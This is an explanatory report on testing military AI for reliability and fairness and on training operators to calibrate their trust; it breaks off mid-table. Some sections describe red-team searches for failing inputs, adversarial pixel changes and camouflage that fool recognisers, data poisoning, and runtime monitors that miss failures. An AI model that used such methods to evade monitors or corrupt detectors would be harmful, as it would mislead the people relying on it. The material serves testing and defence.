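# Testing military AI for fairness and reliability, and training operators to question its outputs

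## What is tested, and why operators are taught to question the machine

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search drone video for vehicles, rank threats, guide weapons, draft documents and sort personnel files. Each use relies on an AI-enabled system, in which a trained model does part of the work. The model is software that engineers build by showing it examples instead of writing out rules. The US Department of Defense reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, published that October by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the watchdog of the US Congress.

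Military AI systems make mistakes, some of which can kill people or end careers. Official policy relies heavily on two safeguards. One is test and evaluation, which means measuring what a system does and judging whether that is good enough for its use. The other is training operators, the people who act on the outputs, to read those outputs critically.

### Four kinds of system

Target-recognition software searches images or other sensor data for things a force wants to find. Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 as its flagship AI project, detects and labels objects in imagery and video. Military commands use it to locate objects and direct analysts to unusual activity in near real time.

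A decision-support system recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. In *Trust and Tech* (2021), Chapa, a US Air Force officer, described a hypothetical tool that sorts the vehicles in a commander's area into civilian and military traffic. The tool is not connected to a weapon, but Chapa pointed out that it still shapes the commander's picture of the battlefield, and that a wrong picture could have serious consequences.

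The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* (2019), a white paper from a panel of advisers to the Secretary of Defense, gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a munition that loiters over an area and attacks radars. It also lists two cancelled American designs that would have met the definition with no AI aboard. Autonomy means handing a task to a machine, and AI is one way of building the machine, so the Pentagon has separate test guidance for autonomy, its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). In practice the two often go together. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites both the basic autonomy that guides some drones in Ukraine and Israel's reported use of AI for targeting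 in Gaza.

Testing also covers office software, including tools that help manage people and chatbots that summarise reports or write computer code. The Defense Innovation Board discussed a model that helps select service members for promotion. Engineers would train it on past decisions, and if those decisions favoured some groups without good reason, the model could favour the same groups. People use chatbots for jobs their developers never trained them to do, so testers have to work out which jobs a chatbot is reliable for, as well as how well it does each one.

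### Reliability, fairness and trust

Reliability is the probability that a system performs as required, in stated conditions, for a stated period of time or number of uses. A detector that works on clear desert imagery therefore has no known reliability over snow until someone tests it there. Engineers usually express a machine's reliability as the average time between failures, which they can project because parts wear out fairly regularly. Software does not wear out, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns test teams that errors from learned models are unpredictable in both timing and size, so testers will need new measures.

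A system is fair if its performance and errors do not differ unjustifiably between groups of people. Bias is a wider term for any systematic skew in a system's outputs, and it can be deliberate. The Defense Innovation Board, for example, wanted targeting systems to be "appropriately biased" toward certain enemy combatants and away from civilians. It used "equitable" instead of "fair" because the military tries to make sure that its fights are not fair. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, later proposed replacing "equitable" with "managing bias", the term used by the US standards institute NIST.

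A detector that mistook one population's farm vehicles for military trucks more often than another's would do unjustified harm in combat. The board seems to have overlooked this kind of error when it suggested that equity might matter more outside combat, because a force means to harm its enemies, whereas a skewed promotion tool harms the force's own personnel by accident.

Over-trust means relying on a system more than its tested performance warrants. It can result from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it does not flag, instead of checking other information. An analyst might accept a marker that the software has wrongly placed on a bus, or overlook a missile launcher because it has no marker. An operator who ignores correct outputs makes the opposite error and loses the help the system could have given. Trainers want appropriate reliance, which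 means operators follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The Department of Defense calls trust calibrated when an operator's reliance matches the system's performance, so someone must have measured that performance.

### The four outcomes of a detector

A target detector either flags an object or does not, and either answer can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. In an invented example, testers run a detector on 10,000 objects, of which 100 are missile launchers. The testers know what each object is from a source independent of the detector. They need this knowledge, called the ground truth, to sort the detector's answers into the four outcomes.

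| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 90 (hits) | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Other objects | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 (correct rejections) | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 90 of the 100 launchers, a detection rate, or recall, of 90%. It wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 other objects, a false-positive rate of 2%. An operator works from the flags, and only 90 of the 288 flags are correct, a predictive value, or precision, of about 31%. Precision is low despite the good detection and false-positive rates because other objects so outnumber launchers that 2% of them is more than all the launchers.

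Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 97.9% here, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 99% on the same objects. The Department of Defense gives a similar example, in which a model that always predicts terrorists are not about to attack would be almost perfectly accurate but useless.

Which errors matter most depends on the mission. A missed launcher may go on to destroy a friendly unit, while a false alarm that nobody catches may lead to the deaths of a busload of civilians. Engineers can usually reduce misses by making the detector flag more readily, but this causes more false alarms, so someone who understands the mission has to decide which balance is acceptable.

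### Why ordinary weapons testing does not carry over

Armed forces already test their weapons at length, and the obvious plan would be to put AI through the same process. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the US Air Force's process as having two parts. Developmental testing checks, during engineering, whether the system meets its technical specifications. Operational testing checks whether representative crews can accomplish a mission with it, in conditions as close as possible to combat. For aircraft, the two phases have traditionally not overlapped. A design that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that passes both phases goes into service. Testing ends once the system has shown it can perform all its intended missions.

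This works because physical systems mostly behave smoothly. If a shell lands where it should at 10 kilometres and at 20, testers can be fairly confident about 15. Where behaviour does change abruptly, engineers can usually predict it from physics. They know that an aircraft's performance can shift quickly near the speed of sound, so they test there. Testers can therefore choose a modest number of test points and interpolate between them.

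A learned model may fail under conditions that fall between the tested ones. A small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, and the Department of Defense notes that in most cases no theory predicts where these jumps will occur. Unacceptable results can be scattered throughout the conditions of interest instead of clustering at the edges, in which case interpolating between test results makes the system look more predictable than it is. The errors are also not always ones a person would expect. Image classifiers, for example, have confused objects as different as a turtle and a rifle. A failed test can also be hard to repeat, because testers may be unable to reproduce the input exactly.

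Testers cannot try every possible input. A black-and-white picture only 10 dots wide and 10 high has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, and a camera image may have millions of coloured dots. Testers therefore have to use a sample, and it has to resemble the war in which the system will operate. The National Academies committee observed that data on rare events are extremely hard to gather and that simulation is the only source of data on events that have not happened yet.

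The Pentagon advises estimating average performance with ordinary statistical methods and looking for the worst cases separately, using red teams that deliberately search for inputs that make the system fail. These searches cannot prove that no failures remain.

Engineers retrain a model when conditions change, and retraining may remove an old fault and introduce a new one, so each new version needs testing. The National Academies committee concluded that AI has no clear line between developmental and operational testing, and that testers have to keep working after a system enters service. The Pentagon has since issued AI-specific instructions for operational testing in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Older AI, in which programmers write the rules by hand, needs much less special treatment because standard software tests apply to it.

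### Where the two safeguards came from

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which the Defense Innovation Board had spent 15 months developing: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The principles apply both in and out of combat, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. "Equitable" commits the department to deliberate steps to "minimize" unintended bias, a softer verb than the board's "avoid". "Reliable" requires that each system have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within those uses throughout its life. In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, reaffirmed the principles and added six tenets for carrying them out. The memorandum, Department of Defense (2021), lists these as governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life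 cycle, requirements validation, a responsible AI ecosystem and the AI workforce. Under the tenet on warfighter trust, which combines the two safeguards, the department is to secure that trust through education and training, and through a test framework that includes real-time monitoring and user feedback. In 2026 GAO found gaps in how far the department had done so.

### The argument that joins testing to training

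Chapa explained the connection by comparing it to flying. A pilot in cloud cannot feel which way is up. The inner ear may signal a turn when the wings are level, so the pilot has to trust the attitude indicator, which shows the aircraft's tilt, over a strong bodily sense. In 1929 Jimmy Doolittle, an Army lieutenant with a doctorate in aeronautical engineering, showed that the instruments were good enough by flying an entire flight under a hood that hid everything else. Other pilots still had to learn to use them, but the Army Air Corps neglected instrument training through the 1930s. When one trainee asked about the dials in 1941, his instructor said they were for airline pilots. A US bomber pilot in England later called instrument practice "the difference between life and death" and urged a trainee to get as much of it as he could.

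Pilots also had to learn when to doubt the dials. The airspeed indicator depends on a tube on the outside of the aircraft. If ice blocks the tube, the needle can stay still while the aircraft speeds up or slows down, and then move when the aircraft climbs. A pilot who knows how the instrument works can recognise this pattern as a fault instead of trusting the reading. Chapa argued that AI puts operators in a similar position. A few specialists test the system and learn how it fails, but other people are using it when a failure occurs.

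His example of such a failure comes from researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Washington, who trained a model to label photographs. Human labellers had identified men in 30% of the pictures of people cooking in kitchens. The model identified men in only 16%, exaggerating a skew already in its training pictures. The researchers found the error because they were experts who knew what to look for, but an officer using a promotion tool with a similar fault probably would not notice it.

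The general claim is that testers find out how a system fails, that training passes this knowledge to the person who must catch the failure, and that each is weak without the other. Suppose testers of the detector in the table find that 160 of its 288 flags come from images taken in low sun, and that only 10 of those are correct, compared with 80 of the 128 flags from images taken in other light. An operator who has learned this will want strong independent evidence before acting on a low-sun flag, where the predictive value is about 6%, and will take the others, at about 63%, more seriously. If the results stay in a test report, all 288 flags look alike to the operator. If nobody ran the tests, an instructor can recommend only general suspicion. An operator who doubts every flag equally must either guess or check them all by hand, which gives up much of the benefit of the software.

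The claim is plausible, but it depends on tests uncovering the faults that will appear in war, and the conditions of a future war are the ones testers are least able to sample. People also have to be able to recognise the faults. The comparison with flying is weakest here, because a blocked tube produces a known pattern on the dials, while a wrong label from a model may look exactly like a right one. Chapa himself acknowledged that it is not always obvious that an AI has failed, or why.

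Updates can make what operators were taught false, so the Department of Defense wants training to continue after a system enters service and to change along with it. The greatest uncertainty is whether operators who know about a weakness will act on that knowledge under pressure, because they need time to check, something to check against and the authority to refuse. Experiments on automation bias are directly relevant to that question. The department advises test teams to measure what operators know about a system's limits, and to judge training quality using representative troops instead of engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews.

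## Measuring reliability before a system is fielded

A reliability figure applies only to stated conditions, so testers write those conditions down before they measure. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook for developmental testers divides testing into four steps. Testers check the data, then the trained model on its own, then the whole system, and they keep tracking performance after fielding. These methods suit models that detect, classify or predict. The department's manual on operational testing does not yet cover generative AI, and systems that write free text need separate tests.

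### Intended use and operating conditions

American testers work from a concept of employment, which describes who will use the system, for what task and how. The concept for a hypothetical launcher detector might specify that analysts will run the software on daylight video from one type of drone, flying between 3,000 and 6,000 metres over open country, and that they will confirm each flag with a second source. Each detail limits what the test must cover and what conclusions its results can support.

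A gun's limits, such as range, rate of fire and weather, are fairly easy to list. A model's reliability may also depend on conditions nobody thought to list, such as how heavily a drone compresses its video. The first list of conditions is therefore a guess, which testers should expect to revise as they find failures.

Writing the description early also helps to show whether a project is feasible. Before anyone compares designs, the Department of Defense wants to know whether enough relevant data exist, whether the aircraft or vehicle can supply the power and cooling, and whether people can do the jobs planned for them. It acknowledges that poor feasibility assessments have led to some of its most costly acquisition failures. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, including that policy should require testers to help shape acquisition strategies and users to give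 continuing input. The department accepted seven in full and five in part, and rejected one.

### Requirements that a test can settle

A requirement is testable if two honest testers with the same results would agree on whether the system had passed. "Detects targets as well as humans" fails this standard because, as the Department of Defense points out, it could mean the best human or the average one, at peak or typical performance. A better version would be: "In daylight over open country, the detector will flag at least 95% of launchers in view and wrongly flag at most 5% of other vehicles, shown with 95% confidence on data the developer has never seen."

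Requirements that come from policy are harder to write. Pentagon rules require autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and someone has to turn this into a hypothesis that a trial could refute. It might specify how many seconds an operator has to cancel an attack and how often operators must succeed. Four of the 10 officials whom GAO surveyed for its October 2026 report said that their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Testers check systems against requirements, so a tenet that never becomes a requirement may well go untested.

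Requirements can also be too narrow. The National Academies committee worried in 2023 that the formal requirements process would delay AI projects, and that a system that tested better than expected might be rejected for missing a narrow specification. Maven's founders had avoided the process by searching the Pentagon's databases for existing requirements that described problems with analysing drone video, then matching commercial software to them. The committee recommended that the Air Force do the same where it could. This saves time, but a requirement written before the model existed is unlikely to specify which error rates are tolerable.

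Even a testable requirement can be wrong for the mission. In a hypothetical case from the Department of Defense, a contractor is rewarded for building a detector that catches as many chemical attacks as possible. The contractor therefore trains it with a heavy penalty for missed attacks, which may lead to so many false alarms that the detector is unusable.

Requirements that look balanced can have the same result. Suppose a detector must have 95% sensitivity, which is another name for the detection rate, and 95% specificity, the share of non-targets it correctly leaves alone. With 100 targets among 10,000 objects, it makes 95 correct flags and 495 false ones (5% of 9,900), so its predictive value is 16%. In general, with sensitivity s, specificity c and a proportion p of targets:

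predictive value = s × p / [s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)]

The result depends heavily on p, which is a fact about the battlefield and not about the detector.

| Targets among 10,000 objects | True flags | False flags | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

If a detector finds 95% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of other objects, a tester who fills half the test set with targets, which makes both kinds of error easy to measure, could truthfully report that 95% of its flags were correct. Where only one object in a hundred is a target, five in six of the same detector's flags would be wrong. It makes more sense to start from the number of false flags analysts can check, estimate how common targets will be, and calculate the error rates required. With 100 targets among 10,000 objects,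 the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for nine flags in ten to be correct.

The choice of score also matters for models that predict numbers. Suppose two models estimate a target's position. One is always 10 metres out, while the other is 1 metre out on 99 occasions and 500 metres out on the hundredth. The second has the smaller average error, about 6 metres, but once in a hundred times its estimate is on a different street. Squaring the errors before averaging them reverses the ranking, because it penalises large errors more. Developers can train a model to avoid extreme errors, at the expense of a somewhat larger average error, but they need to know which errors are acceptable for the mission. The Department of Defense suggests that they train several experimental models with different penalties for misses and false alarms, and plot the results. Commanders can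 then compare the trade-offs, and may need a different model from the one that looks like the best compromise on the graph.

### Test data and ground truth

Ground truth is easiest to obtain on a test range, where testers park the vehicles themselves. For imagery from real operations, analysts have to label what they see, and their mistakes distort the score. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, and a model that had learned to repeat the analysts' mistakes would score higher.

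The Department of Defense distinguishes verifying data from validating them. Verification means checking that the data are correct, properly labelled and free of unwanted bias, including bias against groups that the labels do not identify. It also means checking that no enemy has planted false examples. Validation means checking that the data suit the mission by covering the places, weather and objects the system will encounter, in realistic proportions. Even if the data are correct, a training set with too many pictures of giraffes may lead a model to report giraffes in pictures that have none.

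Testers must also keep the test data away from the model during training. Developers commonly set aside between 10% and 30% of their data for testing and use the rest for training and tuning. If information from the test set reaches the model anyway, which is called leakage, the score partly measures memorization. An image that appears in both sets is easy to find. Leakage is harder to notice in video, where two frames taken a second apart can show the same truck under the same tree, and a random split may put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Splitting the data by flight, place or date avoids this.

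Developers can also leak information from the test set by repeatedly checking their test score and adjusting the model until the score rises. The Department of Defense's manual therefore requires a further, independent test set that developers never see. This set must share no examples with the other sets and must include examples unlike those in training. The rule against shared examples does not ensure independence, because neighbouring video frames count as different examples. For that, testers need footage from separate flights.

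Federal guidance applies the same idea to purchasing. Agencies should test a product before awarding the contract, on data the vendor cannot access, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. GAO found that agencies have struggled with early testing. Officials working on Maven also had difficulty deciding which data and intellectual property rights the government would need. Without the right to inspect the training data, testers cannot rule out leakage.

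For now, experts have to judge how different the test data should be from the training data, because measures of similarity are still a research topic and there are generally no accepted measures of how well a dataset matches the expected battlefield. The Department of Defense warns that testing on data too similar to the training data shows little about how the model will perform in new conditions. If the data are too different, the model fails and testers learn little.

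### Why combat data are scarce and skewed

An air force cannot easily photograph an enemy's missiles from every angle and in all weathers, whereas a company building a driverless car can film more pedestrians. Most of the air force's images may come from one viewpoint, such as directly overhead. Operational records are also skewed because forces look hardest at things they have already flagged, so a launcher that everybody missed may never appear in the records as a launcher.

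In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an Air Force experiment with a target recogniser. The service first gave it data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then switched to data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The recogniser was right only about 25% of the time, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. He may be right, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the published result cannot show which change caused the errors.

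Maven's recogniser had similar trouble. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put its accuracy at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and at less than 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The human figure is an overall score, so it does not show how far the analysts' accuracy would fall in bad weather.

Neither of these older results describes the software in use today. In early 2026 the Pentagon made Maven an official programme of record and pushed for all the services to adopt it by September. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the Maven programme, which includes automated target recognition, from the Maven Smart System, which is a broader software platform. A recogniser's score doesn't measure the reliability of the platform's other functions. Hidden targets also remain a problem. Ihor Matviyuk,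 director of the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captured fewer than half of the targets at the front because they were camouflaged. His figure is an estimate and not a test result, but it goes against his company's interest.

### Simulated data and simulated battles

Developers often fill gaps in their data with synthetic examples, such as computer-generated pictures of missiles. A model learns whatever pattern best separates the examples, and nobody knows beforehand which pattern that will be. If the graphics software gives every launcher an unnaturally crisp shadow, the model may learn to detect shadows, and it will then do well on test pictures from the same software but badly on real photographs. One check the Department of Defense recommends is principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of features along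 which a dataset varies most. If these combinations are very different in the real and synthetic pictures, something is wrong with the synthetic ones, but similar combinations don't rule out a flaw like the crisp shadows.

Testers can also simulate the whole system, its sensors and its surroundings, and run thousands of scenarios that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. The department wants such simulations to run the system's actual software, because a substitute might not fail in the same ways. Even small timing errors can change the results. Testers then have to compare the simulation with live trials, which usually cover only a small fraction of the simulated scenarios.

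DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found one limit of simulation in the early 2020s while developing an AI pilot for dogfighting. The program easily beat a human in a simulator. DARPA then put it in a real aircraft with a test pilot who could switch it off, and the manoeuvres that had excited the researchers were often the ones that made the test pilots end the trial. The simulated test had left out a person whose reactions decided whether the system could be used. Josh Wallin, who wrote the CNAS report on testing, told the story in *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* (Air & Space Forces Magazine). The Department of Defense has since advised planning simulations from the start of a project, making them more realistic in stages, and using them alongside live testing.

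### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system succeeds in any one trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is pⁿ. Testers want evidence that p is at least R, the required reliability. A system that falls short of R might still get through by luck, but the chance of this is less than Rⁿ. To have confidence C in the result, testers choose n so that this chance is no more than 1 − C:

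Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since R is less than 1, its logarithm is negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality. The smallest sufficient number of trials is therefore the following, rounded up:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1. Showing 99.9% reliability takes 2,995. At 95% confidence, the number of trials is close to 3 divided by the tolerable failure rate, so cutting that rate to a tenth takes about ten times as many trials.

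A 95% confidence level means that a system with less than 99% reliability would pass such a test at most one time in 20. The probability that a system that has passed is at least 99% reliable need not be 95%, because it also depends on how reliable such systems usually are.

With one failure in 299 trials, testers can claim only 98.4% reliability at 95% confidence, or 99% reliability at about 80% confidence. To allow one failure and still claim 99% reliability at 95% confidence, they would have to plan for 473 trials from the start. They cannot plan for 299, see a failure and then extend the test to 473, because that gives the system two chances to pass. A system with a true reliability of exactly 99% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If engineers retrain the model to remove the fault, the count, strictly speaking, starts again.

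Good systems can also fail the test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the tolerated rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. This puts pressure on a programme to explain failures away, for example by ruling a trial invalid afterwards. Testers need to define what counts as a failure before they start.

Independence means that the result of one trial gives no information about the result of another, once the true reliability is known. Frames from the same video are far from independent. If every ten frames are near copies of each other, 300 frames amount to about 30 trials, and 30 trials without a failure support a claim of only 90% reliability. The trials must also be a fair sample of the conditions of use, because tests on sunny days cannot establish performance in fog, however many are run.

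The same formula applies to false alarms. To show that a detector's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, the level required in the earlier example for nine in ten flags to be correct, testers would have to run it on 2,995 independent non-targets without one false alarm. Most of the effort would go into finding 2,995 different objects and establishing what each one was, since a computer can process that many pictures in minutes.

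### Testing across conditions

The Air Force experiment changed three things at once, and a designed experiment could have separated their effects. Two sensors, two angles, and either one missile or several make eight combinations. Testers who try all eight can compare the four results from overhead with the four from an oblique angle to see how much the angle matters on average. They can also find interactions, such as a sensor that performs poorly only from overhead.

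Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes unmanageable, since ten factors with two settings each produce 1,024 combinations. Testers can instead use a covering design, which includes every pair of settings from different factors at least once. For ten such factors, six well-chosen combinations are enough. These tests can still miss a fault that appears only when three particular settings occur together, such as low sun, snow and a moving camera.

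Spreading trials over many conditions also weakens the claim testers can make about each one. If they divide 299 trials among eight equally common conditions, each gets about 37, and 37 trials without a failure support a claim of only 92% reliability for that condition. The average can hide a weak condition, since a system that never fails in seven of the conditions and works 92% of the time in the eighth is still 99% reliable overall. If the eighth condition is dusk and the enemy learns of the weakness, it will attack then. Supporting a claim of 99% for every condition would take 299 trials in each, or 2,392 altogether.

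Red teams can look for failures between the tested points by running searches in which each result helps them choose the next input, moving toward inputs that make the system do worse. Automated tools can run these searches, but they need a trustworthy simulation. Testers cannot count the failures found this way in the failure rate, because they went looking for them, so they still need random sampling to find out how common those failures are.

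### Small changes and hostile ones

Engineers use "robust" to describe both a model whose output barely changes when its input changes slightly and one whose worst performance is still acceptable. The Department of Defense considers a system robust if it avoids unacceptable performance across the whole mission. The usual test is to alter typical inputs slightly and compare the outputs. Testers might blur or rotate a picture, or add haze or electronic noise.

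Hostile changes need separate tests because they are not random. Suppose a model adds up small contributions from each of a million pixels in an image. If every pixel gets slightly brighter or darker at random, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically moves in proportion to the square root of the number of pixels, or 1,000. An attacker who knows the model can change every pixel in the direction that most affects the answer, so the total moves in proportion to the full million, about 1,000 times as much. Real models are more complicated, but they often behave like a sum over very small changes, so a model may tolerate heavy random noise and still change its answer after an alteration too faint to see. On the battlefield, an enemy can seldom edit the image itself and usually has to use paint, netting or decoys that work from many angles, which is harder. Testers need to try these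 attacks with physical objects as well as on a screen.

Some tests, such as metamorphic testing, do not need ground truth. Testers change an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer, even if they do not know the answer itself. If they rotate an overhead image, for instance, the model should still give each vehicle the same label. Testers can therefore use unlabelled combat imagery, which partly eases the shortage of data. But the method measures only consistency, so a model that mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher from every angle would pass.

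A model can also be right for the wrong reason. If all the launchers in the data were parked on concrete, the model may have learned to recognise concrete rather than launchers. Testers can estimate which parts of a picture most affected the output, or cover parts of it and see how the output changes. The Department of Defense sees such evidence as a way to tell a dependable model from one that did well by chance on a small set of test cases. It can also help testers find the next condition to test, such as launchers on grass.

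### Whether the stated confidence is right

Many recognisers attach a confidence score to each answer, and operators may use it to decide what to check. To test calibration, testers collect all the answers given with about 90% confidence and see whether about 90% are correct. They repeat this for the other confidence levels and can average the gaps between confidence and accuracy into a single error figure.

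The Air Force recogniser failed this test badly. It was right about 25% of the time, but its own estimate was 90%. Simpson was more worried by the overestimate than by the low accuracy, and called the system "confidently wrong". A score of 90% suggests to an operator that there is no need for the second look that a score of 25% would prompt.

A well-calibrated detector is not necessarily useful. If one object in a hundred is a launcher, a detector that gives every object a 1% chance of being one is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell launchers from other objects. Engineers can correct overconfident scores by rescaling them against held-back data, but the correction works only for similar data. Even a change in the proportion of targets can undo it. In a test where half the objects were targets, the detector in the table could accurately display "95%" beside each flag. If only one object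 in a hundred were a target, 16% of those flags would be correct.

### Proofs, and software that limits the model

Testing covers only the inputs testers try. Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a program has some property for every input in a defined range. An engineer might prove that a collision-avoidance network never advises an aircraft to hold its course when another aircraft is within a certain distance. Such a proof is stronger evidence than any number of trials, but only for the property the engineer specified.

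Formal methods, which use mathematical proofs to check a system's behavior, are severely limited for target recognition because nobody can write a formula for what a launcher looks like. Engineers can prove something narrower, such as that no change in brightness of up to 2% will alter the label on a particular picture. The size of a network is also an obstacle. The Department of Defense cites a 2018 tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 artificial neurons, orders of magnitude smaller than the networks behind large language models. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the rounding errors can add up. In 2025, the department advised using formal methods to supplement physical testing.

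Engineers can also accept that a model will sometimes fail and limit the consequences. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the model as it runs and switches to a simpler, more dependable alternative when the model's output may be unreliable. The monitor may check whether the input is unlike the training data, whether the output is outside the normal range, or whether a tiny change in the input would change the output.

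The monitor can miss failures and raise false alarms. Suppose a model fails on 2% of inputs, the monitor catches 90% of these failures but also rejects 5% of the good outputs, and the backup that takes over after a rejection fails 5% of the time. The monitor misses failures on 0.2% of all inputs. The backup fails on another 0.09% after correct rejections and on about 0.25% after false alarms. The total failure rate falls from 2% to about 0.5%, and nearly half of the remaining failures come from rejecting good outputs. Testers therefore have to measure the model, the monitor, the backup and the switch from model to backup. If the backup is a person, the Department of Defense also lists attention, fatigue and response time as things to measure.

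### From test results to a decision

A set of trials without failures shows only that this version, used in this way on inputs like these, very probably fails less often than a certain rate. Deciding whether to field a system requires more information, which officials have long summarised with technology readiness levels. The scale runs from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the system has worked successfully in operations.

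Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argued that this scale can mislead officials about AI. A model may reach level 7 because a prototype worked in an operational setting, and then fail on inputs unlike its training data. The levels also leave out the quality of the data and whether operators understand the system. They proposed that an AI-enabled system should also have to meet a minimum standard on each of five criteria:

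- alignment, meaning that its behaviour stays within the commander's goals, the law and the rules of engagement
- justified confidence, meaning test evidence that it works reliably enough for the particular mission
- governance, including control of model versions, a way to shut the system down, and monitoring in case its performance drifts
- data readiness, meaning training and test data that are accurate, varied and sufficient for the mission
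- human readiness, meaning trained users and clear procedures for oversight

Requiring a system to pass each criterion is better than averaging its scores, because excellent data cannot make up for operators who do not know when to intervene. The passing standard can also vary with the mission. Browne and Bailey noted that a 5% error rate might be tolerable in a tool that makes recommendations but intolerable in a weapon. This testing takes time, since a model may need thousands of simulated sorties where a physical system needs a few test conditions.

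Standards for reliability are hard to set. The statistics above can help justify confidence in a system, but Browne and Bailey conceded that deciding how much alignment is enough is partly a value judgement, and that complete assurance is arguably impossible. They suggested a pass mark such as extensive testing with no violation of certain constraints. The strength of such a zero-failure test depends on the number of independent trials and on how closely they resemble the war in which the system will be used.

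## Measuring fairness across groups of people

A detector can meet its overall reliability requirement and still make most of its errors on one part of the population. Suppose it fails on 1% of people, all from a minority that makes up a tenth of the population. The failure rate within that minority is then 10%. To find such gaps, testers have to measure the same kinds of error separately for each group.

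### Where bias comes from

*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in August 2025, defines bias more narrowly than engineers often do, as an unintended, systemic and unfair leaning towards or against certain people. Blanchard and Bruun's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had found no agreed definition among experts or governments. The 2025 report traces bias to society, to data processing and development, and to use.

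A system can pick up society's habits from its data, even when the data are accurate. Blanchard and Bruun describe a dataset that correctly records where a force has attacked terrorist cells. If the force watched some districts more closely than others, it probably found and attacked more cells there. A model trained on these records may learn to treat living in a closely watched district as a sign of belonging to a cell, and adding more records of the same kind would only repeat the pattern. The model would then give a shopkeeper in that district a higher threat score than a similar shopkeeper elsewhere, and an analyst might mistake the shopkeeper for a fighter.

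Developers add bias through their own choices. When fighters wear no uniform, a developer needs an indirect sign to identify them, called a proxy. In *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), Bruun and Bo of SIPRI give the example of using prepaid phone cards. If migrant workers also rely on these cards, the system may misidentify them as fighters.

A system can also become biased during use as war changes the local population. SIPRI cites evidence that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict. Suppose a tool that counts civilians near a target misses 10% of people without disabilities and 40% of people with them, because its pre-war training images showed few wheelchairs or crutches. It would miss about 15% of civilians at the peacetime share and 19% at the wartime share, and nearly two-thirds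 of those it missed in wartime would be disabled. A commander who relied on the count would underestimate the harm an attack might do.

These examples show how harm could arise but not how often it does. SIPRI based its analysis on published literature, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed invented cases.

### Testing a detector group by group

Researchers have measured fairness in civilian systems. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight programs that detect pedestrians for driverless cars and compared results by gender, age and skin tone, which an observer can often judge from a street photograph. A military tester would also want to compare results by dress, disability and region, and may need to divide these categories further. On *PMMA* (2026), a dataset of people with mobility aids, detectors had the most trouble with people using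 canes, whom they confused with pedestrians who had no aid. A test that included disabled people only in wheelchairs would not reveal this weakness.

Before comparing error rates, Li and colleagues had two people independently label each pedestrian's gender and age, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a score that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. They used kappa instead of the simple agreement rate because only about 3% of the pedestrians were children, so two labellers who each picked 3% of people at random as children would still agree 94% of the time. The kappa scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.93. Two labellers can still agree and both be wrong, for example if they share an assumption about how women dress.

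The table gives the eight detectors' average miss rate, the share of people they failed to find. The skin-tone figures come from only one of the datasets, so they are not comparable with the other rows.

| Group | Day | Night | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% | 21.5% |
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% | 23.8% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% | 43.9% |
| Light skin | 27.3% | 47.2% | 30.2% |
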